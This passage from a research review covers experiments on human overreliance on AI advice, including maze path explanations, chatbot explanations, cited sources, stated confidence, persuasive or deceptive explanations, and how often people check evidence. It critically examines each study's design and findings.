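The third study was exploratory and tried to make the AI's mistakes obvious. On large mazes, 16 new participants saw a path that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue after crossing a wall. The analysis covered 286 participants, including people from the earlier studies for comparison. Overreliance was 0% in the group that saw the blue path, but that group made only about 45 decisions on wrong answers in total. A system that can colour the illegal part of a path has also already detected its own mistake, so in practice it could withhold the answer. The result mainly shows that people don't accept an answer once they know it is wrong.

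### Pay for accuracy and the price of effort

The fourth study varied the benefit of being right by paying each participant a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one part and $0.50 in the other. All 114 participants worked on large mazes, half with the highlighted path and half without. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the low bonus as with the high one (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3), and about 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it (5.6 to 28.8). The highlighted path, which made mistakes easy to see, thus had a larger estimated effect than multiplying the bonus by 50.

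Higher pay could have worked by getting people to check the AI's path or to solve the maze themselves. The analysis doesn't separate these two effects or show whether the bonus mattered more for people who had an explanation to check.

The fifth study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning less for one that also came with an explanation. The first offer for the maze with an explanation was 50 credits. The next offer fell to 25 if they accepted and rose to 75 if they declined. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 was the value they placed on the explanation, so someone whose final offer was 70 credits valued it at 30.

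Half the participants compared explanations across maze sizes and gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. The other half compared formats on medium mazes and gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the format comparison, 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the difference was about two cents per maze.

These choices fit the idea that people value explanations that save effort. They do not show that people wanted the explanations to check the answers, because someone could also pay for a highlighted path just to feel more comfortable accepting the answer.

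Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. They stopped two preregistered studies early because there did not appear to be a large effect. They attribute this to five paragraphs still being easy to skim, and in one of the studies at least 7 of the 17 participants who had the hard version without explanations said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, so the successful predictions all come from the maze studies.

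### Does verifiability explain the results?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people and AI do better together only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people and AI together did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations.

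The maze experiment is one of those five, so it helped support the theory and cannot also count as an independent prediction. It does fit the theory well, because the highlighted path let people verify the answer quickly and reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes.

The written directions show that verifiability has to be a matter of degree. They contained the same information as the highlighted path, and a patient reader could have used them to check the answer with certainty, yet they didn't help. Fok and Weld allow for this by describing a spectrum on which explanations help by making answers easier to verify. Read this way, their argument is close to the cost-benefit model, but it deals less with motivation and doesn't explain why a higher bonus reduced overreliance when the explanation stayed the same.

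Two kinds of result would count against the theory. In the first, an explanation makes checking much easier but doesn't improve people's performance, even though they are motivated to be right. In the second, an explanation gives people no way to check the answer but still improves their performance more than the AI's answer and confidence score do. Researchers would need to classify the explanations before seeing the results, since otherwise they could call any explanation that failed "hard to verify".

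Fok and Weld expect a path that covers only 90% of the route to be enough to help. They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to decide which exit has the shortest route from the start. Showing only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit should not help, because a person would still have to search for shorter routes to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three should help. If a single path helped as much as three, that would count against the theory.

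They also acknowledge an exception for explanations that show the AI made its decision for an absurd reason, such as diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Such an explanation can warn a doctor not to trust the diagnosis, even though it doesn't show the right one.

### When the right answer is unclear

A large maze is hard because it takes a long time to solve, but other decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this kind of difficulty in Munich by asking 200 online participants to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

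The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified it without AI. One easy biography described someone with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI labeled her a professor, but she was a teacher. A hard one described a woman with a psychology degree who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI labeled her a professor, but the correct label was psychologist.

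The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. According to the fitted models, an average participant would have agreed with the AI's wrong answer at these rates:

| | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (3 biographies)** | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| **Medium (8)** | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| **Hard (3)** | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The first column shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Highlights seemed to reduce overreliance on the AI for easy biographies but not for hard ones. This change with difficulty was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), but the effect of highlights was not significant at any of the three difficulty levels. The experiment varied whether people saw an explanation, not how good the explanation was, and the researchers did not analyse how often people accepted correct answers.

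This is the opposite of the pattern in the maze studies, where explanations helped on the hardest tasks. Zhang and colleagues use Fok and Weld's argument to explain the difference. A highlighted path through a maze lets people check an answer they could not easily have found themselves. Because highlighted words in a biography don't allow this kind of check, people can recognise a mistake only if they already have a good idea of the right answer.

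This explains the results for hard biographies, but the results for easy ones are still somewhat difficult to explain with the cost-benefit model. Reading a short biography takes the same effort with or without highlights, so the highlights should have made no difference. Zhang and colleagues had also expected no effect. If highlights do help on easy decisions, they may work by drawing attention to a silly reason rather than by saving effort.

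### How far a maze resembles a medical or legal judgement

A maze has one correct answer, which anyone can confirm from what is on the screen. Fok and Weld connect this with research on how groups solve problems. Someone with the right answer can convince the others if, among other things, they share the same rules, have enough information and know enough to recognise a correct solution. Mazes and mathematical puzzles meet these conditions much better than questions of judgement do.

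A prediction that a defendant will reoffend is much harder to check than a path through a maze. Highlighting the defendant's age or criminal record shows what influenced the prediction, but the outcome also depends on future events that nobody can check in the file. Some medical diagnoses are easier to check than others. A scan may show something unmistakable, or it may leave two diagnoses open. In the second case, the doctor's task is more like reading a hard biography than following a path through a maze.

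The stakes are also much higher than 50 cents. Under the cost-benefit model, higher stakes should encourage checking, but doctors may have very little time for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of predictions for individual patients and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. The maze results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to the time and effort checking takes than about how often professionals check.

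### Do long experiments make people careless?

Participants in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in a row, and the repetition may make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people who classified 50 biographies each. Some did all 50 in one sitting, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Each block of five contained one wrong AI answer, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

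In three of the four groups, overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points between the first block and the last, according to the fitted model. It fell slightly in the group that had short sessions and no explanations. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. In the single-sitting groups, the time fell by about 14 seconds from roughly 25.

Overall overreliance did not differ significantly between the two designs, although short sessions should have reduced it if tiredness were the cause. The comparison was weak because the groups were small and people in the short-session groups complained about the number of sessions. Participants may also have come to trust the AI more over time, which could also happen outside an experiment.

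Growing carelessness cannot easily explain why highlighted paths worked better than written directions, because both groups solved the same number of mazes. But it could have raised overreliance in every group, so overall rates of overreliance in such experiments may differ from those among people who consult an AI only occasionally.

### Newer tests of the account

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance on AI. Newer work looks more closely at incentives and the effort of checking, although much of it is theoretical. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) combines a model of how incentives affect overreliance with a behavioural experiment. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates many users who influence one another. In one simulation with hard tasks and a poor AI, making checking easier did not reduce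 the harm from overreliance, but making other users' checking highly visible led almost everyone to check. This result follows from assumptions about how strongly the simulated users copy each other.

Evidence from people supports the part of the model about benefits. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and when advice was available, the money made their answers more accurate. Even with the incentive, they were less willing to admit ignorance than people without access to AI. The experiment did not vary explanations, and people who ask for less advice are not necessarily checking it more carefully.

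*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points to a chatbot's tone as another influence, besides effort and pay. In this experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted, and some people checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. A friendly tone may make checking seem less necessary, even though it makes claims no harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept such influences out of the maze studies, for example by never giving the AI a name or personality.

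## Chatbot answers with explanations, sources and contradictions

People can check a highlighted path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a chatbot usually explains its answer in ordinary prose, with nothing to mark which statements are wrong. Readers can look up the facts, or they can judge the answer by what is on the screen, such as how long the explanation is, how sure it sounds and whether it contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues studied this by first watching a small group of people use ChatGPT, then testing what they had observed in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants.

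### Watching people use ChatGPT

In June 2024, 16 people with varying knowledge of language models each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. One was a general question, such as the Olympic one, another was about health or law, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and the third was a maths problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT provided, but could not search the web themselves. The researchers did not vary the answers or explanations at this stage.

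ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in 9 of them. In the remaining case, it did not answer the question. Participants were about as confident when they accepted wrong answers (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted right ones (5.97). The number of cases is small, and Kim and colleagues report these results only as context.

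Participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or telling it that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, but in two of those cases ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so questioning the chatbot often made people surer of their answers without improving them.

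Sources and contradictions seemed more useful. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and found the mistake. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In 4 of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, though, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

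Another participant had to decide whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, checked the individual facts over three more rounds of messages and got the answer right. Contradictions also appeared within single responses. One had Paris hosting the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also had each city hosting them twice.

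Nine of the 16 participants believed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Some believed this because the explanations went step by step, and others because they included sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, though the explanations alone could not have settled the matter.

### Adding explanations and sources

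For the experiment, Kim and colleagues invented a chatbot called Theta and wrote its responses in advance. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Theta's response contained either the answer alone or the answer with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. Each participant saw every version twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Nobody told them how often Theta was right, and they received no feedback.

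The experiment varied whether the answer was right and whether an explanation and sources came with it, but not the quality of the explanation. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so every explanation was post-hoc. The sources were links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All led to real, relevant pages, and most of the information on them seemed accurate, so someone who opened the links beside a wrong answer had a fair chance of discovering the mistake.

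The shares of answers that participants accepted were as follows:

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **Discrimination** | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Participants also saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so some of this agreement was probably coincidence. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

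Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. People therefore got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases. Sources had a clearer effect, increasing acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and reducing acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. The difference between these two changes was significant (*p* = 0.002).

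Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of the improvement on those answers. It also raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points. By the formula from the first section, adding the explanation helps overall if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. Theta was right only half the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is much worse than the best systems. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would get about 74% of the questions right with both an explanation and sources, compared with 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right.

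Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, ChatGPT's explanations of wrong and right answers scored almost the same, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. With sources, the scores were 5.44 for wrong answers and 5.99 for right ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who wanted to ask one from 71.4% to 28.2%.

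### When participants opened the sources

Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the responses that contained links (318 of 1,232). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time. People in the think-aloud study checked sources much more often, in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT provided them, perhaps partly because a researcher was watching.

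When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Even those who opened a link were therefore wrong most of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because those who did were already more suspicious or careful.

When Theta was wrong, people who ignored its links were right slightly more often than people given no links, 19.5% of whom answered correctly. The difference could be due to chance or to which participants chose to click. Many participants did react to the presence of links, however. Some wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave none. Irrelevant links could have the same effect, but this experiment could not show that because its sources were good. The next section describes an experiment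 that tested random citations.

### Explanations that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction:

- Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.
- It claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.
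- It claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, but mentioned that echidnas don't either.

Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not (*p* = 0.002). Without an explanation, they accepted about 73%. A contradiction seemed to cancel the explanation's persuasive effect, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. Participants rated the contradictory explanations only a little lower as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59.

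Kim and colleagues observed these contradictions in ChatGPT's output rather than randomly assigning them. Participants received the questions at random, but each question had only one explanation for its wrong answer, either contradictory or consistent. People may have been more willing to doubt the claim about Brazil than the claims in the consistent explanations, even without the contradiction. A fairer test would compare a contradictory and a consistent explanation for the same wrong answer.

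None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would also make people doubt right answers. That would be a drawback, as in Cabitza and colleagues' puzzles, where misleading explanations made right answers less useful. The contradictions were quite easy to spot because the responses had fewer than 180 words. Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have little or no effect in long or technical answers where readers miss them.

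### Length and expressed confidence

Explanations can also differ in length and expressed confidence even when their facts are the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of both. In the study, 301 people estimated the probability that three language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions were correct. These estimates measure belief in an answer rather than acceptance of it, although participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions.

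Some participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Others saw versions in which the researchers had varied the stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length (long, short or no reason given). Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The researchers balanced these versions across questions, so neither length nor stated confidence indicated whether an answer was right. The models answered about 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

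Participants believed confident answers more than hesitant ones. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with short explanations more than those with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating how often a participant gave the right one a higher probability of being correct. Guessing would produce 50%. Participants reached 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation beyond the stated confidence, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

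With the ordinary explanations, participants scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer, scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it to readers.

To see whether more honest wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues took the ratings they had already collected and kept only those where the stated confidence roughly matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had seen ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, and no group of participants used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

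The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because few of them had the expertise to find better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

### More persuasive explanations

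Longer and more confident explanations are more convincing, so chatbot explanations written to persuade might mislead people more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a certain threshold, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

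One group saw only the model's prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right about 67% to 69% of the time on the students and 72% to 76% on incomes. Both the right and the wrong predictions came from the model. The researchers did not plant false reasons or compare good and bad arguments for the same prediction.

Marusich and colleagues found that participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (*p* = 0.03), but the effect weakened as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had instead predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and make their decisions less accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI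 was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve people's results.

A plain explanation was enough to increase reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some participants off. Participants also took longer to decide after reading them. But the instructions to the model changed its wording in several ways at once, so it is unclear why the effect weakened.

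Everyone in this experiment learned after each decision whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis had suggested that explanations might work better with such feedback, but here they produced no benefit, at least over 20 decisions. The share of participants who outperformed the AI was 30.0% without explanations, 31.2% with neutral ones, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles, though these differences were not significant.

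Language models can write explanations that help people more than this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment on law school admission questions in which people were right 72.5% of the time with explanations from a language model and 48.5% with predictions alone. The AI was right 60% of the time. With the explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, both the highest rates of any group.

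The difference between the tasks may matter. Readers can test an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, but they can't work out whether a student passed from the student's study time and absences. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But it can't be the only reason for the results, because experts' explanations for the same logic questions raised accuracy to only 55.5%. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

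### False explanations and faulty logic

All the wrong answers in these experiments needed a false or weak argument to support them. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such an argument adds to the effect of the wrong answer itself. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI then labelled each headline as true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

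The experiment varied the correctness of the label and the presence of an explanation. A "deceptive" explanation argued for a wrong label and an "honest" one for a right label, so honesty did not vary separately from the correctness of the AI's answer. The fitted statistical model implies these average ratings after people had seen the AI's feedback:

| | Right label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label and explanation |
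|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False headlines** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headlines** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong label caused most of the shift in ratings. Adding an explanation moved them about another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, enough that people on average believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. In a parallel experiment with 610 people and trivia statements, explanations did not significantly strengthen the effect of a wrong label.

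Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty or emotional content, as false news does. A simpler possibility is that people already tend to doubt false headlines and believe true ones, which leaves honest explanations less room to change their ratings. In that case, the larger change would not mean that the deceptive arguments were more convincing in themselves.

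The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether their logic was valid, meaning that the label would have to be correct if the explanation were true. For instance, it would be invalid to argue that a story is false because the newspaper has made mistakes before. Invalid logic made deceptive explanations of false headlines less effective, by an estimated 0.35 points (*p* = 0.02). It made no significant difference to deceptive explanations of true headlines, or of trivia statements, whether true or false.

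As with the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid. Comparing valid with invalid explanations therefore means comparing different headlines, and only one of four such comparisons gave a significant result. This is fairly weak evidence for Danry and colleagues' conclusion that training in logic could help people resist deceptive explanations. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by the explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation for it.

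People may recognise false explanations more easily when they can compare responses. According to *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever type of explanation came with them. When they could compare and rank several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, especially if the explanations were post-hoc, but a false explanation lowered their trust. This result concerns trust rather than acceptance. Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so readers can't make such comparisons unless they ask again or consult another source.

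### Which flaws readers noticed

Participants in the main experiments were not told to look for mistakes in the explanations. Kim and colleagues did ask them to rate how well each response justified its answer, which may have made them read more carefully than usual. Even so, the flaws that affected people's decisions were mostly ones they could see without knowing anything about the subject. For example, anyone can tell that 213 million is about half of 430 million. To spot a false population figure in a consistent explanation, a reader would have to know the real figure or look it up.

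That would explain why participants found the justifications of right and wrong answers equally good, and why they reacted to a contradiction but not reliably to an invalid argument. People can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements on the screen, but to spot an invalid argument they have to ask whether the conclusion could be false even if everything in the explanation were true. They may only do this when they already doubt the conclusion. People also seem to count padding in an answer's favour.

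Readers sometimes react to visible signs in an answer without checking whether the answer is right. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people believed an answer less when the model said it was unsure, even though the researchers had assigned that phrase regardless of whether the answer was right. Such a reaction helps only if the sign is reliable, and developers may have unintentionally made the signs less reliable. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people prefer long, detailed explanations, training models on those preferences may produce explanations that are more convincing than the answers deserve.

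Researchers assigned the length and stated confidence of the explanations but only observed their contradictions and logic, so the evidence that people react to length and confidence is stronger. People who accepted a contradictory explanation may have missed the contradiction, or they may have noticed it and thought the answer was right anyway. To find out which, researchers need to plant errors at random and ask readers whether they saw them, as Park and colleagues did with reasoning about moral questions.

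## How often people open the sources behind an AI answer

Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem to have reacted to links they never opened. If so, even irrelevant sources could make an answer more believable.

### Relevant and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 online participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). Each person asked ten questions on any subject and received answers from ChatGPT, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's group. Of the people who saw citations, 110 got links that Google had found for that answer, and the other 87 got random links from earlier participants' questions.

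The citations appeared as numbers in square brackets, and participants who hovered over a number saw the web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The experiment varied the number and relevance of the citations, but not whether the answers were right. It also measured trust rather than acceptance, because participants never had to use an answer to make a decision.

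Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. In the fitted model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. But in their direct comparison, which used only the random citations that people had checked, trust was slightly lower than without citations (7.55 against 7.73), though not significantly.

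The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could not tell that a link was random until they moved the mouse over it, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. The people in the two groups may have had different rating habits. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, so it understates how much the averages could differ by chance.

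Ding and colleagues found that participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. They counted a citation as checked when the mouse moved over its number. This measure is generous, because hovering reveals only the link's address, which can show that a link is irrelevant but not whether the page supports the answer. The share of answers for which anyone read a cited page was probably lower.

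Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one. That includes 24 of the 96 people with one citation per answer and 59 of the 101 people with five. A row of five citation numbers is easier to touch with the mouse by accident than a single number, which may account for part of the difference.

### Did checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. Applied to chatbots, this idea suggests that people will trust an answer more if they can check it, and that the people who do check will be those who trust it less.

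Participants gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, which fits the second prediction. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which suggests that checking caused the decrease. It could have, because an irrelevant address might reduce someone's trust. But people may also have checked an answer because they already doubted it, as Baier's idea implies. Or a strange answer could have caused both the low rating and the check, without either affecting the other.

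The study's design can't separate these possibilities because participants decided for themselves whether to check, and they rated each answer only once. Ding and colleagues did compare ratings of the three answers before a check with ratings of the three after it, and found no significant change, even when the citation was random. Checking therefore doesn't seem to have damaged trust in the chatbot for long, though it could still have lowered the rating of the answer being checked. An experiment could settle this by choosing at random who has to open the citation and asking for a rating of the same answer before and after.

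Baier's idea also doesn't reliably explain why people do not check an answer. They may trust it, but they may also not care about it, or find checking too much work, as people did with the written directions in the maze experiments. Ding and colleagues' participants had to make up ten questions for a paid study, and may not have cared about the answers because nothing depended on them.

### Evidence on the same screen

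People check much more when the evidence is one click away. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to see the documents it had used. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

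Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. The experiment did not compare good and bad explanations of the same verdict.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Those who had a written explanation read less of the evidence, but their decisions were about as good:

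| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened both documents for every claim** | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| **Used right verdicts** | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| **Used wrong verdicts** | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| **Discrimination** | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This is plausible, but it depends on a comparison with other researchers' experiments, because every group in this one had the documents. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, without saying that the AI was mistaken.

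Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened so many documents because opening them took little effort and fact-checking seemed important. But they doubt that importance alone is enough, since people in an earlier experiment with health questions clicked on sources only about 7% of the time. The task also encouraged reading. In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, and the researchers added the time limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the AI.

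The documents did not name their sources, although the instructions described them all as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for other signs of quality. One wrote that they sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", but participants could not tell from the screen whether a source was respectable.

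People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more often (*r* = −0.29), while people who trusted it more said they used the explanations more often (*r* = 0.26). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits Baier's idea, but participants rated their trust at the end, so what they found in the documents may have affected their ratings. The paper's figures on trust are also hard to reconcile. People who trusted the AI more reportedly followed it more often across the whole sample but less often within each of the three groups, even though average trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

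### Passages, explanations or the whole document

Warren and colleagues always provided the evidence and varied the explanation, whereas Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people either the evidence or an explanation. They asked 162 online participants to check 15 details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta.

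One group could consult the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. A third saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it judged the answer right or wrong. But the same model had produced the answers, and the researchers had asked it to justify each one. Sometimes it rejected a wrong answer instead, and they kept those explanations.

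The experiment varied whether the answer was right and what people had to check it with. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers in the table follow from the two rows above them, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per correct judgement** | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| **Correct judgements** | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
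| **All answers accepted** | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| **Right answers accepted** | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The share of correct judgements did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanation group caught far fewer errors. People with the article caught about 74% of the wrong answers and people with the paragraphs about 81%, compared with about 40% in the explanation group. Discrimination was about 65 points in the article and paragraph groups and just under 40 in the explanation group. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

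If only 10% of the AI's answers were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates, the group given explanations would judge about 92% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% for the group given the article and 84% for the group given the paragraphs. The explanation group would still miss most of the wrong answers. Such a low error rate is realistic, because the model's original answers were all correct and the researchers had to ask it for plausible wrong ones.

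The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. Readers given the paragraphs still have to compare the answer with the article's own words, while readers given the explanation get a ready-made comparison and have no original text to check it against. Irons and colleagues similarly distinguish between automating the search for information and automating the decision.

In an exploratory analysis, the type of material made no significant difference to accuracy on simple details such as a study's location. But on lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with an explanation. People with the three paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the article did. Irons and colleagues speculate that this group preferred to reject answers the paragraphs were not enough to confirm.

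The experiment cannot show how often people would open such material on their own, because Irons and colleagues excluded an article from the analysis if a participant had opened too little or none of its material. They also replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The explanation group missed most of the errors even though its members had opened the material.

### Explanations that people barely read

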